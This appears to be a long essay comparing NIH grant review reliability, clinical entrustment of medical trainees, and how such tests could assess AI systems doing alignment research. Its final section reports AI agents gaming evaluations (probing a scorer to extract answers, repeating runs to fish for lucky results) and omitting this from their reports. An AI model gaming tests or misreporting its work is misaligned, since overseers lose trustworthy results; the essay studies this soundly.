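NIH doesn't normally send one application to several panels, so researchers have had to build their own to measure agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications under conditions close to NIH's own. The reviewers showed no agreement on the applications' quality, in either their scores or their written critiques. They also didn't agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on what was in it.

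For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues had experienced NIH reviewers meet in four panels of 8 to 12 people and score cancer research applications from the same pool of 25. The researchers had replaced all the applicants' names, so reputation should have had little effect. They measured agreement among reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

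| | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary scores | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Final panel scores | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made members of the same panel agree with each other much more, but it didn't increase agreement between panels. The fall from 0.23 to −0.05 may exaggerate the change, because only the stronger applications got a final score and those are harder to tell apart. But in a fairer comparison, of the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' highest and lowest scores also widened, from 0.7 to 1.3 points. That result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

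For example, two panels each gave the same application an average preliminary score of 3.0. In the first panel, the three assigned reviewers moved to a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that this was still a very good score given such serious concerns, and all three promptly changed to a 5. The application's final score was 50 in that panel and 30 in the other.

The chair may have been right about the concerns, but each panel worked out its own idea of what a 4 means, and its members then moved towards that idea together. Their errors are correlated, like those of examiners who rely on the same advisor's reputation, so a dozen similar scores are much weaker evidence than a dozen separate opinions. NIH tells panels that the goal is "clarity, not consensus", but asking reviewers to justify any score outside the range gives them an obvious reason to stay inside it.

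*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement between experts reviewing for a European Union fellowship and training scheme, even before they met. But the largest recent study is closer to the American result. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from differences between applications.

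Hesselberg and colleagues found that consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and that correcting for them completely would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Funders often hope to reduce disagreement by training reviewers or removing harsh ones, but most of the disagreement in the study came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Specialists in an application's field disagreed more than general panel members, perhaps because they notice more to argue about.

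### How many reviewers it would take

As with referees' ratings, averaging several reviews helps most when the mistakes are independent. For that case, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If a single reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.2, the formula gives about 0.43 (0.6/1.4) for three reviewers, and reaching 0.8 takes sixteen (3.2/4). The formula also fits the American panels well. Their single-reviewer agreement of 0.09 implies about 0.23 for the average of three, which matches the agreement Pier and colleagues found between panels before discussion.

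A reliability of 0.43 is hard to picture. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20, and call the "best" 20 the ones that an unlimited number of such reviewers would rate highest on average. If merit and reviewers' mistakes both follow normal distributions, the funder would pick about this many of the best 20:

| Reviewers per application | Reliability | How many of the best 20 get funded |
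|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 12 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 15 |

A lottery would pick 4 of the 20 applications that most deserve the money. Three reviewers do far better, but they still turn down 9 of those 20. With money for only 13 applications, they would fund about 6 of the best 13.

Assigning sixteen reviewers to each application would take a great deal of work. NIH's central review office handled 66,697 applications in 2024, so sixteen reviews of each would come to more than a million. Adding reviewers also can't remove a prejudice they all share, such as one against unfashionable questions, and the formula would count the resulting agreement as reliability.

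Defenders of peer review argue, with good reason, that the low figures understate reviewers' reliability because of range restriction. Reliability is the variance in quality between applications divided by the total variance, which also includes reviewers' mistakes. If the mistakes have a variance of 1 and the applications' quality does too, reliability is 0.5. If researchers study only good applications, whose quality varies less, say with a variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.2 even though the reviewers are just as careful.

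This clearly applies to the American experiment. NIH had funded 16 of the 25 applications the first time and the other 9 after revision, so none were hopeless. It also applies to one funder in the Norwegian data, the Dam Foundation. Its reviewers differed least in the scores they gave but had the lowest reliability, because nearly all the applications got similar scores.

Reviewers seem better at spotting weak applications than at ranking strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* examined whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They did so for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Part of the gap arises because the unfundable part of the scale was much wider, so two reviewers could give very different scores that both fell within it.

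Range restriction is a fair defence of the reviewers, but it doesn't help the funder much. The Norwegian figures are low even though they cover all the applications that reviewers scored, including those the funders later rejected. And a funder that can fund only 13% of its applications has to choose among the good ones, where reviewers are least reliable.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could disagree a lot and still, on average, favour the better projects. The largest test of this is a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* The study compared the review percentile of each of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 with the publications and citations the grant produced.

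Reviewers may favour people who already publish a lot, which alone could make good scores predict good results. To account for this, Li and Agha compared grants from the same study section and year, and adjusted for the investigator's past papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 14.6% fewer publications and 18.6% fewer citations. After adjustment, the differences were 7.3% and 14.8%. So reviewers seem to learn something from an application that they couldn't get from a CV. This is encouraging for new investigators, who have short CVs, but the figures combine them with experienced investigators.

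The effect is small compared with the differences between individual grants. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 14.8% drop is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. If two grants were ten percentile points apart, the one with the worse score would often have led to more citations.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) makes this objection, based on a reanalysis of Li and Agha's data for grants with percentiles of 20 or better. Within that range, the scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because a real average trend across 137,000 grants can be almost useless for choosing between an application at the 8th percentile and one at the 12th. NIH's hardest decisions are now of that kind.

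Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they have the range restriction problem too, and scores might predict results better across all applications. The limit was reasonable because comparing funded researchers with refused ones would confuse the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. Citations are also a poor measure of research judgement, since a popular but mistaken paper can be cited thousands of times.

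### What a wrong refusal costs

Funders usually learn nothing about the projects they refuse, because most of them never take place, at least not in the same form.

When a government stimulus package gave NIDA extra money, it funded applications that had fallen just short of its cutoff. Volkow said at the webinar that NIDA later compared them with grants it had funded in the usual way and found no differences. This suggests that the applications NIDA would otherwise have refused were about as good as some it accepted. Volkow concluded that scores don't predict success, which goes too far, because even a very accurate score would predict only a small difference between applications so close to the cutoff.

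That makes the recent cuts look harmful. According to DrugMonkey, NIH used to fund nearly everything up to about the 9th percentile, but in the 2025 fiscal year the cutoff fell to the 4th. If NIDA's result holds more widely, many of the projects between those two cutoffs would have done as well as the ones just above them. NIH still spent its budget, but it supported fewer researchers.

A new investigator who is refused a grant can lose much more than one project. An established professor may have another grant to rely on, while an assistant professor has a few years of start-up money and a tenure decision approaching. She can revise the application and try again, and 9 of the 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' experiment were funded that way. But each attempt takes months, and she may have to let go of the technician who knows how to do the experiments. If she then leaves research,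 nobody will find out that the panel was wrong about her.

### Trust with an end date

The harm from a mistaken award is easier to limit. NIH makes the award to the university, not the researcher, so the university shares responsibility for the money. The award covers a specified project and budget, usually for four or five years. Reviewers check whether the budget and length are reasonable, but they aren't allowed to let this affect the score. The investigator decides what to do each day within those limits, but she needs NIH's permission to make a major change to the project's scope.

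She also has to send NIH a progress report every year. When NIH funds a grant one year at a time, it can withhold the next year's money if the report is unsatisfactory. Paying in full at the start weakens this check because NIH has already committed that money.

Funders rarely stop a grant midway because they have decided the researcher wasn't ready. The investigator writes the progress reports herself, and a year without results may mean that she is incompetent or that the problem is hard. Stopping would also put her staff out of work and waste the money already spent. (The American government cancelled many NIH grants in 2025, but mostly because it objected to their subjects, not to how the work was going.) So a funder that awards a four-year grant should expect to fund all four years.

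The budget limits NIH's loss to the value of the grant, but it doesn't limit the harm a wrong result can do elsewhere. If the new investigator repeats her old mistake and publishes a paper reporting that a useful drug doesn't kill cancer cells, other laboratories may drop the drug.

The most serious check comes when she applies to renew the grant and reviewers must evaluate the progress she made in the last funding period. That progress is much better evidence than they had the first time, because she chose the question, ran the project and interpreted the results without an advisor. Renewals made up 44% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample.

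Renewal reviewers still see mainly what she has chosen to publish and report. If she misread an assay and nobody has tried to repeat the work, her record may look excellent. Reviewers also compare her with the other applicants. Of the past winners who were about to run out of NIH funding in 2025 and applied for a new R01 or equivalent, only 16.9% got one. That figure doesn't cover renewals, but the same shortage of money affects them, so losing a renewal is weak evidence that the first award was a mistake.

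## How clinical entrustment works, and its use for researchers and AI tools

In clinical entrustment, supervisors decide to let a trainee do a specific task at a stated level of supervision. A medical student may measure blood pressure alone long before she is allowed to do a lumbar puncture alone, and being good at the first doesn't entitle her to do the second. Hospitals therefore give trainees independence in much smaller amounts than a first R01 grant, which gives a new investigator several years to choose her own experiments.

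The named task is called an entrustable professional activity, or EPA. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced the idea in 2005, and *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains how to use it. An EPA describes a piece of work, such as taking a patient's history. That task requires both communication skill and medical knowledge, which are competencies because they describe the person. Supervisors often struggle to mark someone's communication out of five, but they usually know whether they would have to retake the patient's history themselves.

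Close supervision of trainees protects patients, but it should end before trainees qualify, also for patients' safety. Otherwise, doctors will first take responsibility when nobody is there to correct them. The K99/R00 award has a similar weakness because it moves researchers abruptly from mentored to independent work.

### Defining the activity

Teachers first have to choose activities of the right size. A whole specialty is too large, because a single decision about it would be no better than a final examination. Very small activities would create too much paperwork for supervisors. Published lists range from four EPAs for the first year of psychiatry training to 76 for a three-year family medicine programme, and ten Cate and colleagues advise against making many more than ten formal decisions per trainee per year.

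Next, the teachers write down what the activity includes and where it stops. The guide gives the example of an early EPA for medical students, the routine check-up of a stable adult patient:

- The student measures heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, explains each step to the patient, and reports the results with an interpretation.
- She may do this only for patients aged 18 or over whose circulation is stable.
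- Before the decision, she must have made every measurement at least five times. Experienced staff must have watched her make each one satisfactorily at least twice, and she must have discussed a case with a qualified professional.
- She should be ready to do check-ups with a supervisor nearby, but not in the room, before her second full-time clinical placement.
- Her permission expires after a year without practice.

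The limits keep the risk low, but the student still needs the judgement to notice when a patient stops being stable. At that point she is no longer allowed to continue alone.

A vague description of an activity makes its ratings hard to interpret. Lister, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship*, studied 13 EPAs at the University of Minnesota, one of which was entering and discussing orders and prescriptions. Some assessors rated the student's treatment plan, while others rated how well the student could navigate the electronic record. The same score could therefore refer to either of two very different abilities.

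### Judging whether to trust the trainee

Supervisors then collect evidence from several people and situations. They can watch the trainee for five to fifteen minutes, ask nurses and patients about her, or test her on a simulated patient. After she has seen a real patient, they can also briefly discuss how she reasoned and what she would have done if the patient had been different. Asking about a different patient lets them explore rare situations without waiting for one to occur. Good thesis examiners ask similar questions.

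They look for more than skill. In *Entrustment as Assessment*, Ten Cate gives four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. Suppose our student forgets to count a patient's breathing rate. She lacks integrity if she invents a plausible number, and she isn't reliable if she forgets every third time. Humility here means knowing her limits and asking for help when she reaches them.

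Humility matters more as supervision loosens, because a supervisor outside the room may learn that something is going wrong only if the student calls. An able student who never calls could therefore be more dangerous than a weaker one who calls too often.

Integrity is as hard to observe in clinical training as in research, but a ward offers some protection against false reports that a laboratory often lacks. A nurse will probably measure the same patient again within hours, whereas nobody may ever repeat a doctoral student's experiment.

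### One student through five levels

The decision sets one of five levels of supervision. For the check-up, the student would move through them like this:

1. She watches a nurse do check-ups and does none herself.
2. She does the check-up with the nurse in the room, ready to step in.
3. She does it alone, and the nurse comes quickly if she calls.
4. She does it with nobody readily available, perhaps as a new doctor on a night shift, and a senior colleague keeps a distant eye on her work.
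5. She supervises new students who are learning to do check-ups.

Medical students normally aim for the third level and trainee specialists for the fourth. Levels can be split into smaller steps. At the third level, for example, a supervisor might first recheck all of the student's findings, then only the key ones, and later just review them by phone.

A level applies to one activity, so the same person could supervise others doing check-ups while still needing someone beside her for a lumbar puncture. The level also depends on the setting. Mink, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) found in *Level of Supervision for the Entrustable Professional Activities Common to General Pediatrics* that American paediatricians' ratings fell when they moved from general training into a subspecialty, presumably because their patients were harder to treat or their assessors expected more, not because they had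 become worse doctors.

### Bedside decisions and formal ones

Supervisors make informal entrustment decisions all day, often without noticing. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might let the student go in alone and report back. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room. Such a decision covers one patient on one occasion and may rest on little more than a gut feeling.

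Like a driving licence, a formal entrustment decision lasts, and staff who have never met the trainee can rely on it to know what she may do. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore want several staff members to sign it, using evidence from several sources. At Minnesota, committees of trained faculty decide after reviewing a student's ratings from all the required placements, because good ratings from one aren't enough. In the 15 paediatric programmes covered by *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, committees set each trainee's levels twice a year.

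The informal decisions supply much of the evidence for the formal ones. A supervisor who thinks a student is nearly ready can let her work at the next level for an afternoon and check the results closely. By the time a committee meets, it may know how she has handled the freedom it is about to grant. This is the best feature of clinical entrustment, and advisors' letters usually lack it, but it depends on tasks short enough to try in this way.

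### How reliable the ratings are

Entrustment ratings can be fairly reliable, but their reliability varies enormously between institutions. Lister and colleagues collected 10,034 ratings of 398 students from 825 assessors, and calculated that one rating from each of five people would give a reliability of at least 0.8. That implies roughly 0.45 for a single rating, by the formula used earlier for grant reviews, which is about twice the figure for a single review in the Norwegian grant data. The comparison is rough because students probably differ more from each other than grant applicants do. The 0.8 estimate comes from only 72 students and one activity, taking a history and examining the patient.

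Minnesota had trained faculty members to coach students and teach assessors, and had simplified its scale over several years. Lister and colleagues cite a study across several institutions in which the number of ratings needed ranged from 3 to more than 560. The Minnesota students each received about 25 ratings during the placement, spread over 13 activities. At that rate, a school near the top of the range could never collect enough.

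Studies of specialist training also report encouraging reliability figures. *Validity of Level of Supervision Scales for Assessing Pediatric Fellows* (Mink, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.73 for six activities. *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment*, a study of Swiss anaesthesia trainees, found that a reliable rating took at least 12 assessments, covering three activities and four supervisors. Trainees and supervisors chose different levels in a third of cases, and trainees tended to trust themselves slightly less than their supervisors did.

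Agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right. In the 2018 study, ratings rose with each year of training, which Mink and colleagues count as evidence of validity. But assessors usually know what year a trainee is in, and may expect more of senior ones. *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* raises this possibility about its own results, in which physicians placed more trust in more experienced staff. Ratings that mainly track seniority would look both reliable and valid, but would add little information beyond the trainee's year.

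Comparisons between entrustment ratings and other measures are hard to interpret. *Pediatric Fellows and Their Ability to Meet Minimum Supervision Levels at Graduation* (2025) compared committees' ratings of American paediatricians finishing subspecialty training with their certification results. According to *Well, How Did We Get Here?*, a review of paediatric endocrinology, almost 10% fell short of the expected level in their clinical activities, yet more than 70% of those passed the certification examination. The committees may have been too strict, or the examination may have missed some weaknesses, since a doctor can know the right treatment and still be slow to notice that a patient needs it.

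There is little evidence on the most important outcome, which is whether patients do well when supervisors step back. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology*, a 2026 review, describes the research on workplace assessment as still relatively weak, with mostly small studies at single hospitals that don't track trainees over time or measure patient safety. In an earlier national pilot, none of the participating American medical schools felt ready to use EPA decisions for promotion or graduation. So entrustment looks better designed than the academic judgements, but nobody has shown that it predicts how well people work unsupervised much better than those judgements do.

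### Entrustment for researchers

The most direct attempt to bring EPAs into research training was for translational scientists, who try to turn laboratory findings into treatments. In *Developing Entrustable Professional Activities for the Training of Translational Scientists*, Weggemans, ter Haar and colleagues (2021) hoped that clearer training would reduce wasted money and results that nobody can reproduce. They held a focus group in 2018. The next year they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, learn how the group answered, and answer again.

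The panel had 22 experts from several countries, and an item needed at least 80% agreement. After the first round, 89% of the items had reached that level, and after the second all of them had. The result was 17 EPAs in seven sections. This shows that experts can agree on what translational scientists do, but not that supervisors can use the list to decide who is ready to do it.

Zaeri and Gandomkar (2022), in *Developing entrustable professional activities for doctoral graduates in health professions education*, did something similar in Iran for people with doctorates in how to train health workers. Their 24 EPAs include six about research:

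- turning educational needs into research
- conducting and analysing research
- directing and supervising research teams
- writing and publishing reports
- reviewing other people's research
- advising on research.

At least 97% of the panel rated each of the six as important, but importance is the wrong test for an EPA. "Conducting and analysing research" is obviously important, yet it covers most of a doctorate, which makes it too broad for a focused decision. Ten Cate and colleagues reject "care for acute or new patients" for the same reason. *Expectations for PhDs in health professions education* (Gandomkar, Zaeri and ten Cate, 2022) reports a three-round international follow-up study, but that was again a search for consensus.

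*Competencies, Milestones, and a Level of Supervision Scale for Entrustable Professional Activities* (Mink, Myers and colleagues, 2018) presents a scale for how closely to supervise the scholarly work that American paediatricians must do in subspecialty training. Surgeons writing for the Association for Academic Surgery in 2021 suggested assessing trainees in four areas: finding a question, designing and carrying out the study, publishing it, and managing the project. They noted that more than 70% of surgical trainees publish papers during their training, but that assessment of research skill gets relatively little attention.

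There has been little follow-up. *Overview of most literature about EPAs and related concepts 2005*, a bibliography that runs to 2025, lists only the study by Weggemans and colleagues under research EPAs, and four papers under master's and PhD training. It lists more papers on ultrasound scanning. The compilers searched a medical database, so they could have missed work in other sciences.

The competency framework by Verderame and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for science PhDs in general. It divides its ten competencies into 44 smaller ones and describes what each looks like at five career stages. When designing a single experiment, for example, a new student follows protocols and asks for help when needed. An advanced student plans the protocol and chooses suitable controls. A PhD graduate designs and runs experiments independently and predicts the range of possible outcomes. Mentors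 would rate a few of these abilities each month or quarter and compare their ratings with the student's own.

Verderame and colleagues published the framework before trying it, because universities might use an untested scheme to decide who passes, which they thought would be unfair to students. They hoped to test it at several institutions, but published results from such a test are hard to find. The framework also leaves out the main feature of entrustment, because a higher rating doesn't give the student permission to do anything new.

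### Which research tasks can be separated

Some research tasks, such as designing one experiment or analysing one data set, would make good EPAs. They take days or weeks, and an experienced colleague can inspect the result or redo part of it. An advisor can also withhold permission until the student has shown she can do the task.

The proper scope of that permission is less obvious in research than in medicine. Ten Cate and colleagues say that a literature review isn't an EPA, because it is hard to imagine forbidding a trainee to do one unsupervised. That reasoning is sensible on a ward, but in research the danger usually comes from other people relying on a result rather than from producing it. A student can analyse data alone on her first day without harming anyone, provided somebody checks the analysis before it goes into a paper. A research EPA should therefore specify who may use the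 work without checking it first, and for what purpose.

Suppose a laboratory wrote an EPA for testing whether a drug kills cancer cells. At the second level, the advisor would go through the design and the raw data with the student. At the third, the student would work alone and the advisor would check the key results. At the fourth, the student's conclusion could go into a joint paper without the advisor checking it. Before moving the student up a level, the laboratory could require good reports from several colleagues on her tests of several drugs.

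It would still have to decide how much to put in the description. If the description included an instruction to count the surviving cells, she could reach the fourth level without realising that the MTT dye test measures metabolism. If the description left that out, her colleagues would need to see her deal with several misleading methods, each new to her. That is possible, but it would take much longer than watching someone measure blood pressure twice.

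Noticing that a method is misleading can't be an EPA of its own either. The medical guide makes this point about recognising child abuse, which a doctor has to do while examining a child for some other reason. A separate assessment would tell the trainee what to look for. Supervisors have to judge this skill within other activities, as they must with much of research judgement.

Choosing a research programme is the hardest task to separate. Verderame and colleagues list it apart from designing a single experiment. It is a larger task and a less frequent one, since a researcher might choose a new programme every five years. At that rate, collecting the five ratings that Minnesota needed, each from a different occasion, would take 25 years. Five people could rate the same choice, but their ratings would all reflect whatever luck affected it.

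Supervision interferes with this evidence. A student who measures blood pressure in front of her advisor still takes the reading herself, but when she chooses a research programme, even a raised eyebrow from the advisor may change her choice, and then nobody knows what she would have chosen alone.

Advisors can get some evidence from smaller choices. A student decides fairly often which experiment to run next, whether an odd result is worth pursuing and when to abandon an idea. An advisor could ask her to write down each choice and her reasons before they discuss it, then review them after six months. These choices are better evidence than none, but good small choices don't guarantee good large ones, because someone can run excellent experiments on an unimportant question.

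### Rating AI tools by entrustment

Medical educators have started to apply the same method to AI. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating an AI tool on a particular task by its ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (honesty and transparency) and benevolence (acting in line with ethical principles). The proposed tasks are educational, such as screening applications to medical school or assessing the feedback that teachers give. The paper also includes an entrustment scale designed for AI.

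Humility isn't one of their three criteria, although honesty might cover part of it. This seems a serious gap, because if an AI tool screens 5,000 applications and staff check only those it marks as difficult, they depend on it to recognise difficult cases, just as the supervisor in the corridor depends on the student to call.

*SCALES-AI* is a more detailed scheme for teaching emergency medicine. It adds equity as a fourth criterion and rates each combination of tool and task from "not appropriate" to full autonomy for low-stakes tasks. Its example tasks include writing practice questions, giving feedback on students' notes and helping with discussions after a simulation. It excludes clinical use. The rating determines how closely people supervise the tool and how often they audit it. They must repeat the rating if the model, prompt, source material or relevant guidelines change, or if the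 tool's behaviour drifts.

*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) also proposes levels from 0 to 5, this time for uses of AI. At level 5, an AI tool informs important decisions, such as which students need help, and needs the most oversight. A clinical trainee at level 5 needs so little supervision that she can supervise others, so someone who confused the two scales would supervise the AI tool too little. Level 0 covers things AI should not do at present, including making admissions decisions that nobody reviews.

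They also explain how AI systems differ from trainees. A trainee learns from correction and is accountable for what happens, they write, but an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction and may get worse without warning after an update. The claim about learning is a little too strong, because developers can store corrections or use them to train the next version. But a supervisor can reasonably expect a student to do a better check-up the day after being corrected, and can't assume the same of an AI tool. The risk from updates is a good reason to make permission depend on the model's version as well as the date.

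Nobody seems to have tested whether these ratings work. *SCALES-AI*, which came out of a literature review and three workshops, provides a form for recording assessors' independent ratings and measuring their agreement. Those measurements would be a useful start, but *SCALES-AI* reports none. A proper test would have several people rate the same tools on the same tasks, then check whether the tools with higher ratings made fewer serious mistakes once supervision was reduced. This would be much easier to run than the equivalent test on doctors, because an AI tool can repeat a task hundreds of times with no patient involved.

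### Entrustment and academic practice compared

Much of the difference between the two systems comes from the work itself. A hospital can try giving trainees small amounts of freedom because a check-up takes ten minutes and somebody will see the patient again soon. The supervisor can also withdraw that freedom easily, by walking back into the room. A university that doubts a professor's judgement has no equally simple remedy.

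| | Clinical entrustment | Academic practice |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors judge | Whether a trainee can do a particular activity with less supervision | A thesis, a record or a proposal, and the person behind it |
| How often | Informally every day, formally a few times a year | Mostly at a few large steps in a career |
| Who judges | Supervisors who have watched the work, often followed by a committee | Examiners, employers and reviewers who mostly haven't watched it, helped by the advisor's account |
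| How narrowly | One activity, with limits on the patients and the setting | Usually a whole project or career stage |
| How soon errors show | Often within minutes or days, although a missed diagnosis can take months | Often after years, and sometimes never |
| How trust ends | A supervisor steps back in, or the permission expires without practice | A funder refuses the next grant or a university refuses tenure, but the researcher keeps the degree |

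## What the academic tests would show about an AI alignment researcher

AI systems already run alignment experiments and write up the results, so assessors could give them most of the tests that academics face. Testing an AI system would in some ways be easier than testing a doctoral student, because assessors can read nearly everything the system did, run it again and change the conditions. But assessors also rely on knowing how researchers usually go wrong, and an AI system may go wrong in ways they have never seen.

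### A thesis on somebody else's question

Two studies published in 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are the closest thing to an AI system's thesis on alignment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. People may face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

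The researchers scored each method by its "performance gap recovered". Let w be the weak teacher's accuracy, s the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers, and m its accuracy with the new method. The score is

(m − w) / (s − w)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings it to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

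That comparison favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours between them and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned old ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so their methods were partly fitted to the test. Some agents cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. An agent could work out the correct answer to a question by submitting each possible answer and comparing the scores, and agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could do well without using the weak teacher.

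The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they applied the method badly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner set a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small AI models, including deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried each for about half an hour on one chip. They had up to 48 hours to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks without much loss of general ability.

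The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a hidden extra benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

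Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. These people spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. However, only the agents could test and revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

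The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that didn't. In Wen and colleagues' earlier study, agents improved much faster when researchers gave each a different broad direction, because otherwise they converged on a few approaches. The newer agents may have needed less help because they were more capable, or because they all started by reviewing the literature.

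People still made most of the decisions that determine whether research is worth anything:

| Decision | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to study | Researchers | Researchers |
| How to measure success | Researchers | Researchers |
| Which broad direction to take | Researchers, in the more successful runs | Agents, except in runs that began with a human idea |
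| Which methods and experiments to try | Agents | Agents |
| What counts as cheating | Researchers | Researchers set the rules, and Claude models applied them |
| What the results mean for other AI systems | Researchers | Researchers |

Thesis examiners often can't tell how much of the work was the advisor's, but here the division of work is clear. The agents mainly chose the method, which is only one part of independent research.

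The imagined student with the dye test had perfect technique but measured the wrong thing. An agent that improves a model's score on a deception benchmark may likewise have changed something other than honesty. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with several benchmarks for each behaviour, a hidden benchmark, and audits in which another AI system invented new scenarios. When they let agents train against a single benchmark, the results didn't generalise. But people chose these checks, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would have realised it needed them.

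Interpreting the side effects also took judgement. The winning methods lowered models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the check on general ability because each drop was small enough to be chance, but drops in all ten cases probably weren't chance.

AI agents have done worse on more open problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. The better attempt, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after Epoch excluded improper gains and allowed for slower training. Newer models that had probably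 seen the paper on the human technique still didn't match it.

A finished paper can also hide failures. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had older AI models attempt four projects, from idea to paper. Three failed. The fourth, on detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training, passed review at a conference for papers with AI authors. Someone who read only that paper would think much more highly of the system than its record justifies.

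### Questioning the candidate

An AI system could answer a thesis examiner's questions fluently, but its answers may be poor evidence of how it worked.

In Epoch's test, both models struggled to make progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky one would make their method look useful. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its repeats at all. Epoch discovered the repeats by reading the models' working, but even that can be incomplete. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaving out important information it had used to produce its answers.

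A doctoral candidate remembers doing the work, although people also leave things out and sometimes invent reasons afterwards without realising it. In Chen and colleagues' study, every new attempt started a fresh session, and the agent knew about its earlier attempts mainly from a file of notes and the shared results. If examiners questioned the agent at the end, it would answer mainly from those records, like someone who had read the laboratory notebook carefully but did not remember doing the experiments.

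The examiners' questions can also give away the answers. Transformer reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to flag glaring problems, then identified them immediately when users asked. That model could do well in a defence and still be unfit to work alone, because nobody would be there to ask it about the problems it missed.

A newer model made a mistake much like the one with the dye test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra treated this as a key finding about those models' abilities. If an examiner had asked whether the limit was high enough, GPT-6 Astra might well have spotted the flaw.

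Assessors can do better than ask an agent why it made a decision, because they can rerun the decision under different conditions. Suppose an agent says it abandoned a method because training was unstable. Assessors could restart it 100 times from just before that decision, with the records changed to show stable training. If it still abandons the method in most of those runs, instability probably wasn't the main reason.

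Developers can also require an agent to describe its method before it sees any results. Chen and colleagues had their agents do this in a short paper for each method, and a Claude model compared the paper with the code. This stops an agent from changing its description to fit the results, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the method.

### The developer's letter

A developer knows its AI system best, as an advisor knows a student, but it has much more at stake in the assessment than an advisor does. It sells the system, uses it to save its own researchers' time, and may have to decide whether to trust it with safety work.

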